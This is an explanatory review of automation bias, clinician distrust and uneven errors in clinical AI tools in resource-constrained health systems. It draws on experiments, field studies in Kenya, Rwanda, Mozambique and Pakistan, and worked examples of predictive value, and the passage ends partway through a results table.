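# Automation bias, clinician distrust and biased clinical AI in resource-constrained health systems

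## What do automation bias, distrust and bias in a clinical tool mean?

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score, alert or treatment suggestion but leaves the decision to them. Some tools apply fixed rules inside an electronic record. Others read X-rays or microscope slides, and the newest use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in free prose. All of them are sometimes wrong. A patient can be harmed when a clinician follows bad advice, which researchers call automation bias. A patient can also be harmed when a clinician ignores good advice, perhaps because earlier mistakes have made them wary, and this is called distrust, disuse or under-reliance. A tool's errors may also fall more heavily on some patients than on others, which can affect both problems. Health systems with few doctors and few diagnostic tests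 arguably have the most to gain from these tools, but they are the least able to catch the mistakes.

### One visit, four outcomes

Suppose a mother brings a four-year-old with fever and a cough to a small clinic that has run out of malaria test kits. The child has pneumonia. The clinician types the symptoms into the record, and a suggestion appears on the screen.

If the suggestion is pneumonia and the clinician accepts it, the child goes home with the right antibiotic. If the clinician has already settled on malaria and rejects the suggestion, the child goes home with malaria tablets and gets sicker. If the suggestion is malaria, a clinician who accepts it prescribes the same useless tablets, while one who counts the child's breaths and finds them too fast rejects it and prescribes the antibiotic.

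| | The tool's advice is right | The tool's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician follows it** | Appropriate reliance (antibiotic) | Harmful reliance (malaria tablets) |
| **The clinician rejects it** | Wasted benefit (malaria tablets) | Appropriate reliance (antibiotic) |

Appropriate reliance takes up two cells because it means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that this is an ability to tell good advice from bad. On their account, a clinician who accepts everything from a very accurate tool is merely complying, even though they will get most cases right.

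That standard is demanding, and it can differ from what is best for patients. Suppose a clinician is right 70% of the time alone, and uses a tool that is right 90% of the time but whose errors the clinician cannot spot. Patients would do better if the clinician always followed the tool than if the clinician sometimes overruled it on a hunch. Appropriate reliance is the ideal, but how close clinicians can get to it depends on what they can check the advice against.

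### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea came from aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection from pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights that contained opportunities for error. They described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information.

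Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on the tool's wrong advice without verifying it, or despite contrary signs. For example, a clinician hands out malaria tablets because the tool wrongly suggested malaria. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a prescriber who has stopped looking for dangerous drug combinations because software checks for them will miss any that the software misses.

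In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates did simulated flight tasks on a computer: keeping a target centred, watching gauges and reporting positions on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they had an accurate gauge or map in front of them.

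The aided students in that experiment still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, so automation bias can occur even when a tool improves overall performance. They also followed bad instructions from the aid despite underrating its reliability, which they put at about 81% when it was 94%. This suggests that a clinician's stated opinion of a tool is a poor guide to what the clinician does with it. However, the participants were students using a simulator, with no lives at stake.

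Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the field a wider vocabulary. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they named false alarms as a common cause. (They kept a third word, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to what that does to the people left in it.)

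Automation bias is closely related to automation complacency, which AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they rarely fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to settings where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and finds it in experts as well as novices. Complacency and automation bias overlap heavily in practice, since a clinician who has stopped monitoring a system is likely to make errors of omission.

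### Unjustified distrust and its neighbours

Unjustified distrust means rejecting, or not consulting, a tool whose advice would have improved the decision. It corresponds to the "wasted benefit" cell of the table. Several other things look the same to an observer.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls distrust warranted when it comes from the system's actual inability to do the job, and unwarranted otherwise. People misuse a system when they trust it beyond its real capability, and disuse it when they trust it too little. Suppose a clinician has learned that a tool does badly with malnourished infants and overrules it for them. The tool will sometimes be right about such an infant, but the habit can still be sound if the clinician's own judgement is better across all those infants. So rejecting one correct suggestion does not prove that the clinician's distrust was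 unwarranted.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm because it is an algorithm, or after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the phenomenon and tested it in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten more rounds. The model was the better forecaster, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake.

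None of the five experiments involved clinicians, and the aversion is not universal. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. They avoided it when they thought it less capable. Many people would want medical care fitted to the individual, so aversion may be stronger there than in, say, sales forecasting.

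A clinician may also never open a tool for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it, such as a long queue, a power cut or the lack of a licence. Lack of access alone can explain much of this non-use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that adoption of general-purpose AI probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The patient loses the same benefit whether the cause is distrust or non-use, but better evidence of accuracy might persuade a distrustful clinician and would not help one without a connection.

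### Two meanings of "bias"

In this literature, "bias" can refer to clinicians or to software. Automation bias is a cognitive bias in the clinician. A biased tool makes systematic errors that fall more on some patients, diseases or places than on others. Either can occur without the other. For example, a clinician with strong automation bias may use a tool whose few errors are random.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes bias, which distorts results systematically, from random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. For example, two tools each screen the chest X-rays of 100 people who have tuberculosis, 20 of whom also have HIV. Each tool misses ten cases, so both detect 90%. The first tool's misses fall by chance, so about two are among the people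 with HIV, or about one in ten of that group. The second tool's misses are all among the people with HIV, so it misses half of that group.

Real tools make uneven errors of this kind. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on a large set of images. The share of diseased patients the model labelled as having no finding differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, a gap that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

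The two biases can also reinforce each other. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak, which keeps finding dengue in people with colds after the outbreak has passed. People also tend to give too little weight to how common a disease is, which is called base rate neglect. In an online experiment, 46 lay participants sorted fictitious patients into cold, influenza or dengue, with help from a model trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for participants to rely on the advice appropriately, and its skew and their base rate neglect reinforced each other. The study was small and used invented patients, so it is better evidence that this effect can happen than of how large it would be in a clinic.

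### What "resource-constrained" means

A resource-constrained health system is short of trained staff, diagnostic tests, medicines, digital records or money. Most such systems are in low- and middle-income countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to figures cited in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Kenyan clinics.

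In Kenya and many other countries, the person using the tool is often not a doctor. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma, deliver much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Patients who reach a clinic may still get poor treatment. Agweyu and colleagues report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. This is the main argument for giving decision support to existing staff.

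The definition of automation bias also fits these conditions somewhat less well. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew to be accurate, so following the aid against a gauge was clearly a lapse. A clinical officer with no X-ray machine, no malaria test and nobody to call has much less to check a suggestion against. If that officer accepts wrong advice, the patient suffers the same harm, but the cause may be a missing test rather than carelessness, in which case telling the officer to be more vigilant would achieve little.

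### Why acceptance rates show neither failure

Hospitals and software companies can easily count how often clinicians accept or override a tool's advice. The count means very little unless they also know whether the advice was right.

Two hypothetical clinics each receive 100 suggestions, 80 of them right. Clinicians at the first clinic accept the 80 right suggestions and reject the 20 wrong ones. Clinicians at the second accept all 20 wrong suggestions and 60 of the right ones. Both clinics have an acceptance rate of 80% and an override rate of 20%. But the first clinic makes no mistakes, while the second makes 40 by accepting 20 wrong suggestions (harmful reliance) and rejecting 20 right ones (wasted benefit).

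*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists three signs of excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy. This test would miss the excessive reliance at the second clinic, where both figures are 80%. Another is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones, which the second clinic does show (100% against 75%). The third is that people accept more of the wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone than of the right suggestions in cases they would have got wrong alone.

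Researchers can apply that last test only if they know what the clinician would have decided without the tool. If the clinician already suspected pneumonia and the tool then suggests pneumonia, accepting the advice may reflect agreement rather than influence. Von Felten and colleagues, using a scheme from earlier work, therefore excluded every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice. In most recent experiments, participants make a decision, see the advice and decide again. A change from a wrong first answer to the tool's right one is a beneficial switch, and a change from a right first answer to the tool's wrong one is a harmful switch.

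Two ratios then summarise the clinician's behaviour:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of beneficial switches divided by all the cases where the clinician started wrong and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times the clinician held firm divided by all the cases where the clinician started right and the tool was wrong.

A perfect clinician scores 1 on both measures. One who always defers to the tool scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never changes an answer scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

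In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias through harmful switches, in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions beside the images. Harmful switches occurred at a rate of about 7%, although overall performance improved. Experts do not repeat their own estimates exactly, so some of these switches might have happened without the AI, and the figure may slightly overstate its influence.

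A before-and-after design is hard to run in a working clinic because the advice often appears while the clinician is still writing notes. Researchers usually have experts judge the advice afterwards instead. In the Kenyan trial, a panel graded the quality of the advice separately from the officers' adherence to it. Adherence could be partial, because an LLM's answer can contain several suggestions and a clinician may follow only some of them.

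Acceptance figures do not capture errors of omission, because when a tool fails to flag a dangerous prescription, there is no alert to accept or override.

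## Why do clinical tools go wrong where local data are scarce?

Developers train most clinical AI tools on past cases, such as X-rays labelled by radiologists or text written by clinicians. These tools tend to work best on patients, machines and notes that resemble their training data, and very little of that data comes from poorer countries.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers often reuse the competition datasets to train and test later tools. About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, and 1.0% used data from Africa. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found that roughly three-quarters of public abdominal CT datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Africa has 2.2% of registered health-AI trials and South Asia has 1.0%, according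 to *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These counts leave out the private hospital data behind many commercial products, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

A shortage of local data can produce systematic errors by several routes, and one tool can suffer from more than one of them.

### Patients missing from the training data

Tuberculosis often looks unusual on an X-ray when HIV has badly weakened the patient's immune system, and sometimes the X-ray looks normal. Software trained mostly on other patients may therefore miss it. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, reviewed a year of records from a clinic for advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. A commercial program had scored the X-rays of 238 patients from 0 to 1, with the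 manufacturer's default cut-off of 0.5. Clinicians, working independently of the score, diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of these patients, of whom the program had flagged only 58.

That 50% detection rate is uncertain. Laboratory tests confirmed only about a fifth of the diagnoses, so some of the "missed" patients may not have had tuberculosis. Ruano Camps and colleagues suggest that the training data could explain the misses, but so could a cut-off set too high for these patients.

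Normal readings also vary between populations. Air is thinner at altitude, so healthy people there carry somewhat less oxygen in their blood. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed records from Kenyan clinics where an LLM advised clinicians. In Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, and the reviewers counted this as an error. Most medical writing probably describes patients living nearer sea level, which may explain the mistake. A clinician who believed the flag might investigate the patient for a lung disease they do not have.

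### A different mix of diseases

Developers have trained many AI tools for skin conditions on photographs of possible cancers, but patients at a primary care clinic in a poorer country are more likely to have eczema, scabies or a fungal infection.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from the effect of skin tone. They measured the balanced accuracy of a model trained on skin-cancer images, which is the share of cases it gets right in each category, averaged over the categories. The model scored 0.62 on the kind of images it was trained on. On a collection made up mostly of other skin conditions, it scored 0.21, even though the researchers had fitted a new final step using examples of those conditions. Guessing among the seven categories in that collection would score about 0.14. Models trained on a broader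 range of skin images did better, at 0.34 to 0.36.

The gap between skin tones was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and inconsistent in direction. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and another model did worst on the darkest. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about a Google model tested on 2,500 cases from Californian clinics. The model's errors were associated with certain categories of disease, not with patients' demographics. When the researchers resampled the clinicians' photographs to match the mix of diseases in the development data, the model's top three diagnoses included the right one in 84% of cases, up from 74%.

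Neither result rules out a problem with dark skin. Kunwor and colleagues had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, and the Californian data included just 63 cases recorded as having either of the two darkest skin types. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025), the diagnostic accuracy of the skin model SkinGPT-4 differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin. Both skin-disease studies used American data, so they are indirect evidence about clinics in countries such as Malawi. Still, they suggest that adding photographs of darker skin to a cancer dataset would leave much of the problem unsolved.

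Even when a tool covers all the relevant diseases, a change in how common they are alters what its results mean. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who do not). Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 20% have the disease | Clinic where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
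| True positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| All positives | 260 | 116 |
| Share of positives that are true | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The tool is identical in both clinics, but a positive result is much less likely to be correct in the second. A clinician there who treated every positive would treat more than five healthy patients for each sick one. Clinicians can also learn to ignore the tool after repeated false alarms. Where the disease is more common, positive results are more reliable and negative results are less so. At the Maputo clinic, about half of the patients screened had a tuberculosis diagnosis, including 58 of the 170 whom the program had not flagged.

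The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but in practice they often change too. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports a specificity of about 84% for tuberculosis X-ray software across a whole population invited for screening. Earlier studies had found values from under 50% to 62%, because they counted only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Healthy people with clear lungs are easy to classify, so including them raises the figure. A health ministry that read only the higher figure could greatly underestimate how many false positives the software would produce in a chest clinic.

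### Different machines and different notes

Many image-reading tools score each image and flag those above a cut-off. At a new hospital, the scores may stop separating sick patients from healthy ones. Or they may still rank patients roughly correctly but shift up or down, which leaves the cut-off in the wrong place.

Researchers usually measure the ordering with a statistic called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested chest X-ray models on images from a second American institution. One model's average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. With its original cut-offs, however, the model detected only 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema), down from 42.4%, a failure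 that could not be seen from the average AUROC alone.

Hospitals within one country can differ enough to make a tool less accurate. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai chest X-ray system on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals with varied equipment. Average AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.970, but sensitivity fell further, and the system detected only 67% of cases of collapsed lung tissue. Resetting the cut-off for flagging a finding is much cheaper than retraining a model, but someone has to notice that the cut-off is wrong, and they need confirmed local cases to reset it.

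Unfamiliar shorthand can cause errors in an LLM, much as an unfamiliar X-ray machine can in a model that reads scans. In the Kenyan notes, clinicians wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", meaning the patient looked reasonably well. Agweyu and colleagues found that the model had read it as "female genital circumcision". The clinician who typed the note would probably spot that immediately, but misread drug names, which the reviewers put in the same group of errors, could be harder to notice. Such misreadings were rare.

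### Labels that repeat old mistakes

Training labels record what somebody diagnosed or noticed, which sometimes differs from what the patient had. If clinicians have tended to miss a disease in one group of patients, a tool trained on their records will tend to miss it in that group too.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it can look violet or dusky. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared images of the same disease in a widely used set of skin photographs labelled with visible signs. The odds of a "redness" label on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. At that ratio, if half of the light-skinned images of a disease had the label, about 15% of the dark-skinned ones would. A model trained on these labels reproduced most of the gap on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it was not given the patients' skin type.

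Li and colleagues could not confirm that the missing labels were missed signs. They compared the labels with separate written descriptions of the images, but the result was inconclusive, and the descriptions came from dermatologists who had looked at the same photographs. They also tried three automatic methods for finding faulty labels, all of which were worse at finding possible missed redness than a baseline that used only the name of the disease. This is likely because the methods look for labels that differ from a trained model's predictions or for which those predictions are uncertain, and a model trained on the omissions may reproduce them.

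A tool could also learn wrong diagnoses from a clinic's records. Suppose a clinic without malaria tests has for years recorded many children with pneumonia as having malaria. A tool trained on those records would suggest malaria for the next child with pneumonia. If the clinic then tested the tool against its own records, the suggestion would count as correct.

### Advice that the clinic cannot follow

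A medically sound recommendation can be useless if the equipment or drugs it calls for are unavailable. Advice to confirm a diagnosis with a CT scan does not help a clinical officer whose nearest scanner is a day's travel away, and if the pharmacy never stocks the first-choice drug, the officer has to improvise. Such advice may delay treatment or lead a family to spend its money on an unnecessary referral.

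The field evidence comes mainly from the Kenyan clinics. Agweyu and colleagues report that when the LLM's recommendations were inappropriate, it was often because they named tests that the clinics lacked or medicines outside the local formulary. But reviewers judged that 99% of responses fitted local guidelines, and that only seven of 1,469 failed to suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources. These were private urban clinics with laboratories, imaging and fairly good supplies, so the same advice would probably fit less well in a rural dispensary.

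### How much accuracy do tools lose when they move?

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI tools that were approved or already in clinical use. In the country or city where they were developed, the tools averaged 82.9% accuracy, against 77.3% for clinicians on the same cases. Elsewhere, the tools lost this advantage. They averaged 74.1%, against 76.3% for clinicians, a difference that was not statistically significant.

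The two sets of figures come from different tools and diseases, so the drop of almost nine points is only a rough guide to how much any one tool's performance would fall. The search also ended in January 2024, before most clinical trials of LLMs. None of the patient groups came from a low-income country, and fewer than 5% came from lower-middle-income ones.

Individual studies differ widely in how much performance models lose in new settings. A review, *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, describes a model that detects tears in the body's main artery. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital, and training on some local data raised it only to 0.74. The loss was smaller in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models that predict childhood anaemia in countries left out of the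 training data. Their AUROC was already modest before the test and dropped modestly, to between 0.58 and 0.69, with the lowest values in Ghana and Liberia.

Some models seem to lose little accuracy when used on data from a new region. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on African brain scans and on comparable American and Dutch ones, and found no consistent gap in performance. At outlining tumours, the best model did slightly better on the African scans, with an overlap score of 0.86 against 0.82 on the Dutch ones (1 is a perfect match). Training two of the models on more Dutch scans improved their results, which suggests that a dataset's size may matter more than its origin.

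This is encouraging, but the test was easier than use in a working clinic. The researchers gave the best tumour model a box drawn around each tumour, and they fitted part of the other systems to scans from each dataset. The Nigerian dementia data covered only 50 people. The patients with dementia were also much older than the healthy people, so the models may have been partly detecting age.

### How well do language models do on African cases?

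The strongest evidence against expecting clinical tools to fail where local data are scarce comes from LLMs. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Five LLMs answered them, as did Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Senior doctors then rated the answers to a sample of 506 questions, using a 5-point scale for each of 11 measures, including safety and understanding of the local context.

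All five LLMs outscored the clinicians. Gemini-2, the best of them, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points (0.38 to 1.10, depending on the measure). When the questions were in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still beat the clinicians. (A later Kenyan paper quotes a larger drop from the Rwandan study, of 0.2 to 0.3 points.) The fifth model, Meditron, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

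That Kenyan paper, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar test with 507 short case descriptions written by Kenyan nurses. Family physicians rated answers from five LLMs and from mostly early-career Kenyan doctors. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the LLMs 4.25 to 4.72. The LLMs also scored much higher for including critical information. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

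A third benchmark, AfriMed-QA, is a large set of English-language multiple-choice questions from African medicine. According to Rutunda and colleagues, its developers found that LLMs performed differently on African questions than on US medical exam questions. Rutunda and colleagues think that differences in diseases, symptoms and health infrastructure probably explain part of this.

These results make it hard to argue that LLMs simply lack the medical knowledge for African primary care, but they probably overstate the models' lead over clinicians. In the Kenyan test, the researchers told the LLMs to act as a professor of primary healthcare, but asked the doctors to advise a nurse as they normally would. The doctors' typical answer was 100 words long, while each model's typical answer was between 377 and 1,015 words. Longer answers can include more of the details that raters reward, and their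 length may have shown raters who wrote them. Agreement between raters was also only slight to moderate. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that doctors may sometimes have scored lower because they sensibly allowed for cost and supplies.

A vignette also leaves out much of what makes care difficult, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. In Rwanda, nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 submitted questions, for reasons that included missing information and inaudible recordings. A working clinic cannot turn away patients whose histories are incomplete. Vignette scores don't measure whether a clinician would follow good advice or catch bad advice, or whether the patient would recover. A tool with a high average score can still give a few dangerous answers.

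### Errors that nobody can measure

Scarce local data make errors more likely and also make it harder to find out how common those errors are.

To measure a tool's sensitivity, a clinic needs patients whose disease has been confirmed by other means. If 2% of patients have the disease, the clinic would need to give about 1,000 people a reliable confirmatory test to find 20 cases. If the tool detects 18 of those cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. To check whether the tool does worse in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the clinic would need to test about 10,000 people to find 20 cases in that group.

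In Maputo, the national tuberculosis programme adopted the manufacturer's cut-off until someone could calibrate it locally. Researchers who examined the first year of use found too few laboratory confirmations to establish the software's true accuracy. Mouheb and colleagues likewise name the small size and limited variety of African brain-scan datasets as the main barrier to testing models properly.

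People who can check these tools are also scarce. Wong (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, reports interviews with 21 health-AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, who described weak local oversight and a reliance on foreign experts and datasets from richer countries. Most interviewees were grantees of one Canadian funder, so their experience may not be typical, but teams with less funding seem unlikely to have more help.

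Expert review is also expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid doctors $9.17 for each assessment. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked an LLM one question every working day, checking the answers at a tenth of that fee would still cost more than $13 million a year.

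## How does over-reliance turn a tool's error into a clinician's error?

A wrong suggestion harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, the clinician could catch the wrong suggestion of malaria by counting the child's breaths. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a trained person might not do so. They have tested some of these reasons on clinicians, others only on the public, and at least one hardly at all.

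### Anchoring on the tool's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information received. A clinician who reads "malaria" in the tool's output before examining a child may look for reasons to reject it, instead of considering all the likely diseases.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice pulls it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

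If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the tool's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the pathologist moved halfway towards the tool's figure. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54%. In their pathology experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate.

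Moving halfway toward the tool's estimate is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one. It becomes harmful when the tool is badly wrong and the clinician cannot tell, and therefore gives its answer the usual weight.

If anchoring matters, a tool's answer should have more influence when clinicians see it before making their own diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI model's help. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis first, and others saw the model's first. Xu and colleagues called physicians "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case the model got wrong. Among physicians who read explanations written by an LLM, the deferential share was 19 percentage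 points higher when they saw the model's diagnosis first. However, each of the experiment's eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so the gap amounts to three or four people. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

A clinician's error can also persist because the tool makes the same one. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment in which AI advice reinforced pathologists' mistaken estimates by matching them. The researchers called this false confirmation. A count of harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, would miss these cases because the pathologists were wrong from the start.

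### Saving effort and looking less closely

Accepting a tool's suggestion is much quicker than counting a child's breaths properly, which takes a full minute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This is good evidence that people give up accuracy to save effort, but annotating data is very different from treating patients. Clinicians plausibly do the same, though this is less well tested.

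The effort needed to check a tool's advice may depend on the kind of advice. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis written in prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped more with spotting abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

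People may also stop checking a tool's suggestions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), citing the 2010 review of complacency and bias, attributes this to the way people divide limited attention. A tool that is right 95 times out of 100 makes them more likely to stop, because a clinician who checks every suggestion will find 95 of those 100 checks unnecessary.

The best clinical evidence on attention comes from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Their gaze also changed when the prompts were wrong. These misses are errors of omission. The drop is large, but the study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors. It also doesn't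 show that a run of correct outputs caused the lapse. Showing that would require comparing readers who had just seen the tool succeed many times with readers who had not.

### Persuasive prose and shared responsibility

LLMs can make a wrong answer sound well reasoned. To test how this affects people, Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants had help from an AI that was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some saw only its answer and confidence, while others also read an explanation written by an LLM.

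| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The LLM's explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. In one case the AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the LLM's explanation supported the error by describing the mole's two halves as mismatched, which a lay reader could easily find convincing.

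The primary care physicians seemed much harder to mislead, since their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. But the physicians had a much harder task, and their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left very few right answers for the AI to overturn. The effect of fluent prose is therefore well supported for lay people but still unsettled for clinicians.

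Shared responsibility is the least tested of these explanations. A clinician may check less carefully because the software seems to be checking too, or because the blame for a mistake would be shared. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registration from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists this "diffusion of responsibility" among the suspected causes. The trial did not test it, since both groups had the same tool and bore the same responsibility.

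All of these explanations could also apply to a human adviser. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as AI. Wrong advice made them less accurate regardless of the label. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice with that label still reduced their accuracy. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in ignoring a confident second opinion.

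### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of the trial that LUMS registered, the most direct test of how wrong LLM advice affects physicians in a lower-income health system. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians from several Pakistani institutions each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

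The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. LUMS describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says a trained doctor should be able to spot them. Using the recommendations was optional, and both groups could also use conventional resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

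Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, sets out the marking scheme. Participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
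|---|---|---|---|
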